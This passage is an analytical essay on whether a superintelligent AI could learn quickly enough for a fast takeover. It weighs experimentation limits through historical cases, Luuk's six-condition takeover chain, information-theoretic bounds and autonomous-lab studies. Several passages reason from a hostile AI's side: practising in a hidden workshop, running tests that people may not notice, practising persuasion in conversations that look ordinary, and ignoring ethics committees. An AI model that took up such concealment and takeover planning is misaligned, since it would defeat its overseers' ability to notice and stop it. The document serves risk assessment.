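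An AI with complete records would be far above the threshold, so it would not waste trials in this way. But the model assumes that the learner finds out how good each component was. Funding agencies often grade specific parts of a proposal, but when a rocket explodes, its builders may not know which of its thousands of parts failed. Remembering every explosion won't tell them if their instruments did not record the cause. All three fields in the study also involve things that other people had already done many times, unlike a technology that nobody has yet made work.

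### Learning before doing

Engineers can try to avoid a failed full attempt by learning before doing, which means gaining knowledge through theory, simulation or small-scale tests. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) studied when this works, using 23 projects in which drug companies developed manufacturing processes. Some of the drugs were conventional chemicals, which the companies could use deep theoretical and practical knowledge to make. The others came from biotechnology, where people often described production as more of an art than a science. Projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner for the chemical drugs, but more laboratory work did not seem to save any time for the biotechnology drugs.

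A plausible reason is that engineers can use theory to work out how a small test relates to the full-scale process. A large tank of hot liquid loses heat more slowly than a flask, and a chemist who can calculate the difference can use results from the flask to predict what will happen in the tank. Without the theory, the chemist mainly learns how the reaction behaves in flasks. Pisano's sample is small, though, and companies that did more laboratory work may have differed in other ways.

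Even experience with the real process may not carry over to a new site. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, some of what chip makers learn while developing a process is specific to the plant where they develop it, so they lose that knowledge when they move production elsewhere. An AI that practised in a small hidden workshop would probably have to relearn some things when it expanded.

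The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, tested only one of its two designs as a complete bomb before using it in war. That design was the implosion bomb, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The project tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Three days earlier, it had dropped the other design, a gun-type bomb that fired one piece of uranium into another, on Hiroshima.

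The designers trusted the gun-type bomb without a full test because they could test most of its parts separately. Guns were a familiar technology, and the designers could fire this one with ordinary uranium, which would not cause a nuclear explosion. Separate experiments told them how the enriched uranium would behave. They also had a strong reason to skip a full test, which would have used up uranium that had taken years to produce. The implosion design needed many explosive charges to produce one smooth, inward-moving shock wave, and a small unevenness could ruin it. Many smaller tests with other metals in place of the plutonium did not make the designers confident enough to use this bomb without a full test.

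Both designs worked the first time. In hindsight, the implosion bomb would probably have worked over Japan without the test in New Mexico, but its designers did not know that. An AI in their position would have to choose between running a test that people might notice and risking its only attempt on a design it was not sure of.

The project's leaders had originally planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb as well. In 1944, physicists measured small samples of plutonium from a reactor and found that it released too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had come together properly. Because they had a good theory of chain reactions, they could predict from this measurement that the bomb would fizzle, and they abandoned the design without a failed full-scale test.

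### Ruthenis's argument against the need for practice

Ruthenis argues in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that an AI could in principle replace practice in this way in any field. His argument has five steps:

1. Skill consists of rules of thumb, which link an environment and a goal to an action that is likely to achieve the goal.
2. Anyone who knows how the environment works can derive these rules without trying the actions.
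3. Practice is therefore useful only because it reveals how the environment works.
4. There are other ways to find that out.
5. A superintelligence would be much better than people at deriving actions from such knowledge, so it could succeed at the first try in fields where it had never practised, including nanotechnology and manipulating people.

His example for the second step is noughts and crosses. Someone who had forgotten the game and reread the rules would see at once that the centre square is a good place to start, without playing any practice games. He thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way for them to learn. They also work things out from first principles too slowly for it to help in a fist fight, for example. He points out that people have had some success in fields where failure is deadly, so they must be able to learn about those fields without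 failing in them.

The second step seems right for noughts and crosses, where the rules are the whole environment. In a larger game such as chess, a player who knows the rules must still calculate an enormous amount, but needs no further information. The fourth step is harder to defend, because Ruthenis himself says that in practical cases we aren't given the rules and have to infer them from how things turn out. The developers in the circuit board case had to be told that the boards were yellow, or see it for themselves.

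Several readers criticised this part of the argument. One called it a straw man, arguing that people who emphasise practice claim only that some contact with reality is necessary, not that theory is useless. Ruthenis agreed that he should have discussed more moderate versions of the view, but he thought they were based on the same confusion between practice and knowledge.

The same reader argued that contact with reality is necessary because people can measure physical quantities only to a limited precision. Ruthenis replied that if a technology needs more precision than anyone can achieve, nobody can build it by trial and error either. This is true, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because a trial can supply precision that wasn't available beforehand. A gunner who can't measure the wind well enough to hit a target with the first shell can see where that shell lands and adjust the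 aim for the second.

Others doubted that an AI could simulate the world well enough to replace experiments. One pointed out that engineers don't calculate everything from the basic laws of physics. They use simpler models, and they need experiments to build those models and learn where they hold. Newton's laws predict the motion of the planets very well, but nothing comparably simple predicts a rocket engine or the stock market. Another reader noted that the computation needed to simulate electrons exactly grows exponentially with their number, so above a certain size it is easier to build the thing and test it. An exact description of 300 interacting two-state particles can require 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations need far less computation, but somebody has to check them against reality. This reader thought large quantum computers might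 eventually remove the obstacle, though an AI would first need access to them.

A third objection was that Ruthenis had given no example of a major advance in physical technology made without practical experience. He didn't name one in reply, but argued that engineers could build a rocket that worked the first time if they learned enough from small experiments, including ones that did not involve rockets. In his view, they don't because building prototypes is usually cheaper.

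The gun-type bomb is close to what Ruthenis describes. Its first complete explosion succeeded, and its designers had learned what they needed from smaller experiments. Those experiments were themselves trials, so the bomb is not an example of learning without them. Ruthenis's rocket would also need trials, so his reply only partly answers the critics' second premise, that only trials can supply the missing knowledge. His reply is a stronger objection to the idea that people would recognise what was going on, because a series of measurements on metal samples could be for almost anything, whereas a crashed rocket shows everyone that somebody is building rockets.

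### What AlphaFold does and does not show

When a reader argued that experiments could not be reduced to zero, Ruthenis answered with the example of AlphaFold. It learned to predict protein shapes from existing data, so those data must have contained enough information to determine the shapes. He expects the same to be true of nanotechnology. The laws of physics are simple and affect everything we observe, so existing observations may leave only one design, or very few, for an AI to find. He admits this is an informal judgement.

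Sokolsky had already questioned the comparison in *Contra EY*. He noted that AlphaFold 2, the version available in 2022, predicted one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins change shape under different conditions, such as when the acidity around them changes. It also did not cover groups of proteins that bind together, or the metals and other small molecules that many proteins need. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with one another and with many other molecules. But Sokolsky's broader point still holds, that predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a set of new proteins that work together as a factory.

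AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over about fifty years and put in a public archive. It made many future experiments unnecessary because it had learned from past experiments on the same kind of object. The proteins were mostly products of evolution, which had already eliminated countless versions that did not work. No archive of working or failed nanofactories exists.

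Nobody knows how many other datasets hold answers that people have overlooked, as AlphaFold's did. An AI would do best in fields where people have recorded many experiments but not analysed them well. It could also combine records from fields whose researchers rarely read one another's work.

### Where simulation stopped in nanoscale engineering

Yudkowsky's scenario ends with tiny machines made of diamond-like material, and some researchers have tried to take the first steps towards building them. In the early 2000s, a group centered on Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to develop a nanofactory that would assemble products atom by atom. They aimed to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Most of what they published was theory and computer simulation.

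One of their papers examined the seemingly easy step of using a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool touches the surface, the atoms attach, and the tool pulls away without them. At this scale, the tool holds the atoms with chemical bonds, which have to break before it can release them. The researchers calculated that the atoms would readily attach to the diamond, but that pulling them off again with the tool would take less energy than leaving them there. In their simulations, a tool with germanium at its tip left the atoms in place once in five tries, and one with silicon never did. In a later, more detailed simulation by members of the group, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

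The two simulations gave success rates of 20% and 100% for the same operation. More computing power might have shown which was closer to the truth, but only an experiment could have confirmed it, and nobody got that far. The collaboration's one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, had to see the individual atoms of a diamond surface before it could tell whether it had placed two atoms correctly. The team used a microscope that scans the surface with an extremely sharp tip, and after ten months it had a few poor images.

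Moriarty later explained that diamond was so difficult because repairing a damaged tip was slow. When a tip gets damaged during work on silicon, researchers can often restore it by pushing it gently into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. His team moved to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch they could flip by mechanical force.

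The simulations modeled how carbon atoms would behave, but the project stalled because the microscope was hard to maintain. Even a perfect simulation of the tool would not have helped with that. A superintelligence might have foreseen the problem, since people who used these microscopes knew how they repaired their tips. In that case it would have chosen another material from the start and saved ten months, but it would still have needed to find out whether its choice worked.

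This is weak evidence about nanotechnology in general, because the project was small and short of money, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who first developed the idea of nanofactories, had treated diamond as a deliberately difficult test case. Living cells already build complicated molecular machinery without any of these tools, and researchers have made simple devices out of DNA. An AI that started from biology would have much more recorded experience to learn from. But the first steps towards the diamond version show that its designers could not yet replace experiments with calculations, and did not know in advance which experiments they would need.

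### Which tasks are likely to work the first time

These cases suggest that an AI's chances on a first full attempt depend more on how much can be learned beforehand than on whether the task is new. The gun-type bomb was new, but it worked because its designers could test the pieces separately and predict from theory how they would behave together. A task is much harder to get right without practice if small tests are a poor guide to the full attempt, as Pisano found in biotechnology, or if the result depends on local details that nobody has written down.

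A design's tolerance for error also affects whether a first attempt succeeds. Von Hippel and Tyre mention safety margins in bridges, spare components in computers and parts already proven elsewhere, all of which let a designer succeed without knowing everything. An AI could therefore improve its chances by choosing a crude plan made of familiar parts over an elegant one that needs every part to work exactly as calculated.

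The number of new steps also matters because errors accumulate as a plan gets longer, as one of Ruthenis's critics pointed out. If a plan has 20 untested steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 36%. Having a second, independent way to carry out each step would raise that chance to about 95%. But independence is hard to guarantee, since one mistaken belief could ruin both methods. Preparing the backups would also take more time and involve more people and equipment.

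By these standards, an AI would have a good chance of succeeding on its first try at using a weapon that people have already built and tested. It would have a very poor chance with an economy of machines that could run without people, because that would involve an enormous number of interacting parts, most of them in places with local conditions nobody has recorded, and the AI could not test the whole thing on a small scale.

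Manipulating people is harder to classify. An AI that talks to millions of people can practise persuasion constantly, in trials that look like ordinary conversations. It could probably learn a lot before it tried to persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The responses of governments, companies and armies to an open bid for power would be harder to rehearse, because they would be reacting to the AI and to one another in a situation none of them had faced before.

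## How far greater intelligence reduces the number of trials

Even if an AI could not avoid trials altogether, it might need far fewer than people would. The number depends partly on how much information each trial provides, because no learner can get more from a result than the result contains.

### The floor set by information

Suppose that exactly one of a million possible designs works and that all of them are equally likely to be the one. A yes-or-no result can at best rule out half of the designs that remain. Nineteen results can separate at most 524,288 possibilities and twenty can separate 1,048,576, so a learner needs at least 20 results to be sure of the answer, however clever it is. In general, if there are N equally likely hypotheses and each trial yields at most b bits (one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey), the minimum number of trials is

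n = log₂(N) / b

rounded up. An instrument that can show 1,024 distinguishable readings yields up to 10 bits per trial, and two such readings could identify the right design out of a million.

Noise raises both minimums. If a yes-or-no result is wrong one time in ten, it conveys at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from 20 results to about 38. If noise leaves the instrument able to distinguish only 32 readings, each reading conveys at most 5 bits, and the learner needs at least four.

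Researchers rarely come close to such small numbers of trials. Someone who can only build one design at a time and see whether it works will need about half a million attempts on average. To need only 20, the learner must find tests that each eliminate half of the remaining designs, which takes intelligence. The laboratory robot Adam, which studied yeast genes, used a similar method. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that Adam's software held a set of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would discriminate among them, ran the experiments and then revised the probability of each hypothesis.

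The minimum number of trials depends on what the learner already knows. If published records rule out all but a thousand designs, ten yes-or-no results are enough, and if they rule out all but one, the learner needs none. Information theory therefore cannot show that an AI would need any trials for a particular technology.

The calculation also assumes that only random noise makes results misleading. King points out that the physical world does not try to deceive scientists, whereas people in business, politics and war often deceive one another. An AI testing a new alloy would not face deception, but a government's security service might deliberately mislead an AI testing how the service reacts to intruders.

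### Measuring a pinball table

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses pinball to show how chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Predicting one more bounce would require measuring the ball's starting position five times as precisely, and more thinking cannot replace that measurement.

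A reader of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* used the example to argue against Ruthenis. A real table has worn bumpers and small irregularities that nobody has recorded, so the reader thought no AI could play at expert level on its first try from a photograph alone. But the reader accepted that an AI wouldn't need the thousands of games a person needs. It could have the ball rolled over the whole surface from several directions and at several speeds, film the motion, and do the same for impacts on the bumpers. People or robots would have to set up the sensors.

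Ruthenis replied that this supported his view, since the sensors would show how the table behaves without anyone having to practice. The two hardly disagree about pinball. Measuring the table replaces nearly all the practice games, but someone still has to get to the table and roll a ball across it.

The reader expected an AI to take the same shortcut with nanotechnology. It could build and measure a library of small structures and use the measurements to predict the properties of many more, whereas a cruder method would build trillions. The reader thought the final result would be the same either way, and that the open question was whether a superintelligence could compress 500 years of research into five weeks or fifty years.

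### Luuk's model of choosing what to test

Luuk offers a formula for how much intelligence speeds up a search. An agent has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A share r of them are productive, meaning that testing one leads to an improvement. The agent's intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that its next test is productive is therefore

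β + (1 − β)r

To compare a more intelligent agent (βh) with a less intelligent one (βl), divide one chance by the other:

M = [βh + (1 − βh)r] / [βl + (1 − βl)r]

M is the speed-up, the factor by which the more intelligent agent shortens the average wait for a productive test. With βh = 0.9 and βl = 0.1, it works out as follows:

| Productive share (r) | Tests per success, β = 0.1 | Tests per success, β = 0.9 | Speed-up (M) |
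|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.10 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 1.11 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 9 |

When half of the hypotheses are good, choosing at random works nearly as well as choosing carefully. As good ones become rarer, the speed-up rises towards βh/βl, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it.

Luuk then simulated the search. Each simulated world has 100 real hypotheses, and the value of adopting one depends on which others the agent has adopted. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, as in a technology tree. Most of the worlds also contain useless hypotheses, up to nine for each real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital worlds and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses need official approval, which multiplies the time needed to test them by 20 in the digital case and by 5 in the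 physical case. The times below are averages over 100 runs and measure how long the agent took to make every improvement it could find.

| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (perfect chooser) | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Little knowledge, digital | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
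| Little knowledge, digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Little knowledge, physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

In a world where the agent already knew most of what it needed, adding useless hypotheses made the ordinary agent more than four times slower but barely delayed the superintelligent one. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeover, because intelligence gives a big advantage only when the search is hard, and in physical fields where the search is hard, the tests are also slow. So the AI could be nine times faster than people and still take a long time.

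In his most striking comparison, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical world and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap comes from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. He also made the physical world more rugged, meaning that the value of each hypothesis depended on more of the others. In both worlds the perfect chooser ran about nine tests. Nine tests could take nine days if each took a day, or more than two years if each took three months, so the conclusion that physical progress is slow depends on how long real trials take.

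Luuk also concludes that approvals slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. In the digital worlds, the superintelligent agent took nearly five times as long with approvals, and the ordinary agent took 1.6 times as long. But approvals added fewer units of time for the superintelligent agent (41) than for the ordinary agent (56). Even with approvals, the superintelligent agent finished well before the ordinary agent did without them.

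### Six conditions for a fast takeover

In Luuk's account, slow testing would break one link in a chain that leads to a fast takeover, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. The chain has six conditions:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either knows enough already or lacks some essential knowledge.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it gets it quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
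5. Having both the knowledge and the control makes it competent to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that competence to do so.

The simulated searches are relevant mainly to condition 3, and the approvals to condition 4. Luuk grants that an AI could learn quickly if everything it had to test were digital. Condition 5 is nearly true by definition.

He presents the chain as sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe, and allows that a catastrophe could also happen by accident or more slowly. An AI that spent three months on experiments would fall outside the definition of "fast", but that time would be of little use to people who hadn't noticed that the experiments had anything to do with a takeover.

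### What the model leaves out

The ceiling on the speed-up is the ratio of the two intelligence levels that Luuk chose. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist. His simulations also include a less capable agent with β = 0.009, for which the ceiling is 100, and the superintelligent agent beat it by a factor of 55 in the physical world without approvals. If human scientists are closer to β = 0.009 than to β = 0.1, the same model supports a far larger advantage for the superintelligent agent.

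The model also keeps β the same however hard the search is. An agent with β = 0.1 finds the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether it is choosing from ten candidates or ten million. Real researchers would presumably do worse as the pool grew, and a superintelligence might lose less of its skill. Its advantage would then grow with the difficulty of the problem, without a fixed limit.

The model is too generous to the AI in one respect. If one hypothesis in a million is right, the perfect chooser picks it on the first test, so it must have had all 20 bits of information before running any. That is possible only if the evidence it already had contained the answer. Luuk acknowledges that this is unrealistic. It also undermines his separation of intelligence from knowledge, because a high β can mean either that the agent is good at choosing tests or that it has already worked out the answer.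 Ruthenis and his critics disagree about how often an AI could work out the answer in advance.

Each simulated test settles one hypothesis with a yes or a no. Luuk argues that more informative tests would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor, which he thinks his ceiling already covers. This seems wrong. The perfect chooser's total of about nine tests is a minimum only because each test can confirm just one improvement. A laboratory can measure thirty substances in one blood sample, and an agent that could design tests like that would need fewer than nine.

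The model also fixes the time each test takes, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. He grants that a superintelligence might invent quicker tests, but says it would have to check each new method by experiment at the old speed. He also admits that better instruments could make everything afterwards much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. Suppose the physical search needs nine tests that take 100 units of time each, or 900 in all. If the agent first spends 200 units developing a method that is ten times as fast, the nine tests then take 90 units and the whole project takes 290.

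### Acceleration in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Researchers often compare this software with a simpler way of choosing, which gives some idea of how much good choices save in practice. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews these comparisons, most of them in chemistry and materials science, using two measures.

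The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. If random choices take 120 experiments to find a good enough catalyst and the software takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor is the best result the software has found after a given number of experiments, divided by the best result the reference method has found after the same number.

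Reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They appeared to increase with the number of dimensions, or settings an experimenter can adjust, such as temperature or the amount of each ingredient. With ten possible values per setting, three settings give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. Random search wastes more effort as the number of combinations grows, while software that learns how the settings affect the result can ignore most of them. Luuk's speed-up rises for a similar reason when productive hypotheses become rarer.

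The factors vary with how researchers calculate them. One group searched for tough structures and compared its software with a grid of 600 designs. The acceleration factor was 18 if the target was the best result from the grid, but 56 if it was the best result the software had found. The factor of 100 came from a simulation based on experimental data. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven came from running both methods on real experiments. Most of the others came from replaying old data, where the software could choose only among experiments already done.

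Enhancement factors varied even more. The largest was 23, but two studies using data from the search for tough structures found maximums of only 1.1 and 1.2. Adesiji and colleagues explain that the factor depends largely on the problem. A single random experiment will typically give a middling result, so no method can beat random search by more than the ratio of the best possible result to the median one. If the best alloy is only 20% stronger than the typical one, even a superintelligence could not exceed a factor of 1.2. The advantage usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, then shrank as random search caught up. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports that after 100 experiments, its two best methods could expect results 1.8 and 2 times as high as those from random sampling.

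In further simulations, Adesiji and colleagues found that the software needed more experiments when only a narrow range of settings gave good results. In the hardest of these searches, noise sharply increased the number of experiments the software needed before its advantage peaked.

Only a few of the comparisons involved human experts. In one, 50 chemists and an algorithm each tried to find the best conditions for the same reaction, using data from earlier experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's over the first five experiments, presumably because they already knew something about such reactions. By the fifteenth experiment, the algorithm had overtaken their average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a much simpler search for the best temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed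 ten.

### Language models as experimenters

Most of the software in these comparisons used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. Researchers have since begun letting large language models pick the experiments. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix three dyes with water until the mixture absorbed light like a target. Without being told that the task was about colour, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 for the first two and had not matched the third after 48.

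Part of the difference may come from how the two methods started. The Bayesian method began with 12 random mixtures. Claude began each run with equal amounts of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone, so after five trials it had seen what every ingredient did. Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target, so luck could also explain some of the gap. Claude did not make each trial faster. The robot took about 4.5 minutes per mixture whichever method was choosing, and the choice took less than 20 seconds.

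Language models have done worse on harder problems. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-dimensional search for a catalyst in which a language model and a team of human experts each had 160 experiments. The model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. They spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, while the model spent about one.

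In Möller and colleagues' own laboratory, a language model supervised a search for a liquid whose drops would meet a surface at a certain angle. A light had shifted slightly, so the camera failed to measure two of the drops. The program recorded both failures as 180°, a terrible result, which steered the search away from some of the most promising mixtures. When the language model reviewed the data, it found that it should have treated the failures as missing measurements. But nobody had told it about the light, and it had no sensor to detect the problem. A more intelligent model might have corrected the records sooner, but someone would still have had to find the shifted light and fix it.

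It is not always clear whether language models learn from their experiments. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) reported that randomly shuffling the results given to models did not affect their performance. The models seemed to rely on what they already knew, and they did worse than standard algorithms. More recent models do better. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which tested models on gene experiments, every model did worse when it could not see earlier results, though a program trained specifically for the task still beat them. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, found signs of both prior knowledge and learning in a task run entirely on computers. The model's first choice was already close to the best that random search found, and swapping the scores of earlier trials changed its next choice in every case they tested. But *Does reflective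 LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no sign that repeated feedback helped more than a single recommendation, although its evidence was too weak to show that the two were equally good.

Prior knowledge helps most with things people have already studied. Möller and colleagues note that language models are strong when the chemistry resembles well-documented reactions, and that standard algorithms are often preferable when it doesn't. An AI trying to take over using a technology that nobody had built would have less prior knowledge and would depend more on learning from its own results.

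These studies mostly compare today's algorithms with random search or another simple method, and none of them measures what a superintelligence could do. A median acceleration of 6 is therefore weak evidence of how close the algorithms come to the fewest trials that could supply the needed information. A better experimenter might achieve a much higher acceleration in the same laboratory.

In another respect, the laboratories make the problem easier than it would be for an AI inventing something new, because people had usually decided in advance which settings the software could change and how to score the results. When von Hippel and Tyre studied new factory machines, they found that problems came from things like the colour of a circuit board, which no designer had thought to include. Choosing well among the listed settings does not help if the one that matters is missing.

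Language models can sometimes revise the list of candidates themselves. Möller and colleagues tested a model in a computer search for porous materials that could separate two gases. The model found that most of the combinations it was considering could not be built, so it stopped the search, replaced them with a list of feasible ones and kept its earlier results. The new search improved the best score only from 0.487 to 0.502.

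## How long the trials take

A language model can revise a list of experiments in minutes, but then it has to wait for the results. The length of the wait depends less on the total number of trials than on how many of them have to follow one another. If S is the time needed to build or borrow the equipment, R is the number of rounds and C is the cycle time, then the calendar time T is

T = S + R × C

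A round is a batch of trials that run at the same time and whose results the learner needs to design the next batch. The cycle time is the time from the start of a round to its results.

A wheat breeder who gets one harvest a year can sow ten plots or ten thousand. Sowing more plots gives a better chance of finding an outstanding plant, but five generations still take five years because the breeder has to wait for each harvest before crossing the best plants and sowing their seeds.

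Extra capacity removes some rounds. A breeder with room for only 20 varieties at a time needs five harvests to compare 100 existing varieties, but would need only one with room for all of them. More land would not let the breeder test the offspring of plants that have not grown yet. Similarly, an AI with plenty of money could eliminate the rounds caused by a shortage of equipment, but not those that depend on the results of earlier rounds.

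### What sets the cycle time

The length of some trials depends on biology. Researchers who make a protein in living cells have to insert the DNA and wait for the cells to multiply. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, told Scientific American that making proteins without cells is one of the fastest methods because it skips that wait.

Trials on people can take much longer. According to *Contra EY*, Moderna needed only 45 days to get from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first batch of its vaccine. The United States authorised the vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the sequence. In between, the company had to give volunteers two doses four weeks apart and then see who fell ill. Recruiting more volunteers produced a result sooner, because more of them caught the disease each week, but it could not shorten the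 four weeks between doses.

Wear also limits how quickly a trial can finish. An engineer who wants to know whether a bearing will last ten years can run it hotter and under a heavier load, so that it fails within weeks. This works only if the engineer already knows how the extra heat and load relate to ordinary ageing.

In other cases the equipment is slow. A commenter Sokolsky quotes in *Contra EY* estimated that a computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product, even in a plant that already has the right machines. At that pace, six rounds would take between 1.6 and 2.8 years. Manufacturers make chips continuously, so some are always coming off the line, but a designer who changes something still waits months to see the result. The commenter expected a superintelligence to shorten the process and wondered whether it could get down to ten weeks or to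 one. Either would require faster machines, which somebody would first have to design, build and install, so the AI would be accepting a larger S in the formula to get a smaller C.

Other delays come from rules that people impose. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety already limits how fast people adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce those limits. A hostile AI could ignore an ethics committee, but it would still have to wait the four weeks between doses. It would also face other people's rules and queues whenever it used their laboratories or factories.

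### Six rounds in six months

An experiment that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 shows how these delays add up. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and having it look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method uses the contents of broken-open bacteria, which can still build a protein when supplied with DNA and the right chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture has produced.

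Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of experiments. A plate has 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 recipes with four copies of each, plus samples for comparison.
2. A program rejected designs that broke the rules or that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them and designed the next round.

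After six rounds, the cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Smith and colleagues report testing a total of about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, but elsewhere they give the figures as 29,527 recipes on 480 plates.

They report that the work took six months. The last three rounds took two months, so the first three must have taken about four. They do not say how much of this time was spent on preparation and how much on running experiments. A typical reaction took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so the reaction time for all six rounds adds up to between five and eight days. Running 36,000 reactions of 20 hours each one after another would have taken 82 years. Running them in parallel removed nearly all of that time, and equipment and people account for most of the six months that remained.

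The robots could not process a whole round at once. Even 480 plates in six months is fewer than three a day, and the largest round had 146 plates. If the rounds were evenly spaced, each took about six weeks in the first four months and about three weeks in the last two.

The trials also took a lot of human work. In the first round, copies of the same recipe on the same plate often gave very different results. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, replaced others that tended to settle out of solution, and checked the changes by hand. Typical variation within a plate then fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. Staff also wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the bacterial extract, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, though most of the suggested enzymes were not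 for sale.

Even the record came from a manual test. Staff retested the best recipes in small tubes because reactions get more oxygen there than in the robots' plates. The cheapest recipe yielded about 3 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only about 0.3 in a plate.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got access to the internet, data analysis software and a paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat, and staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that making these changes together makes it hard to tell what caused the gains. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Michael Jewett, whose group held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 had proposed some of the crucial cheap ingredients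 before it saw his paper, but part of the progress came from reading and better materials rather than from trials.

The new recipe also worked less well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve of them, a standard test detected only six. Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*, that success with more proteins would take more rounds.

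The experiment partly supports both sides of the argument. The chemistry needed only about a week, so a better-organised laboratory could probably have done the same six rounds in a few weeks. That would leave people much less time to notice an AI doing something dangerous. But GPT-5 started with a working laboratory and a staff who fixed problems it could not reach, so S was small. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that practical details of laboratory work still need experienced operators.

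Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, thinks automation could also shorten the wait between one research group's result and another group's next experiment, a delay caused by slow communication rather than by natural processes or equipment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he says scientists working on the same disease usually learn of each other's findings through papers, every year or two. He proposes having 100 AI scientists test different hypotheses in one robotic laboratory and share all their raw data daily, including data from failed experiments. Kelly's company sells such laboratories, and nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale he proposes.

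### Two decades of learning to drive

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human player within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and developers used the better data from those drives to improve the software again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of the loop.

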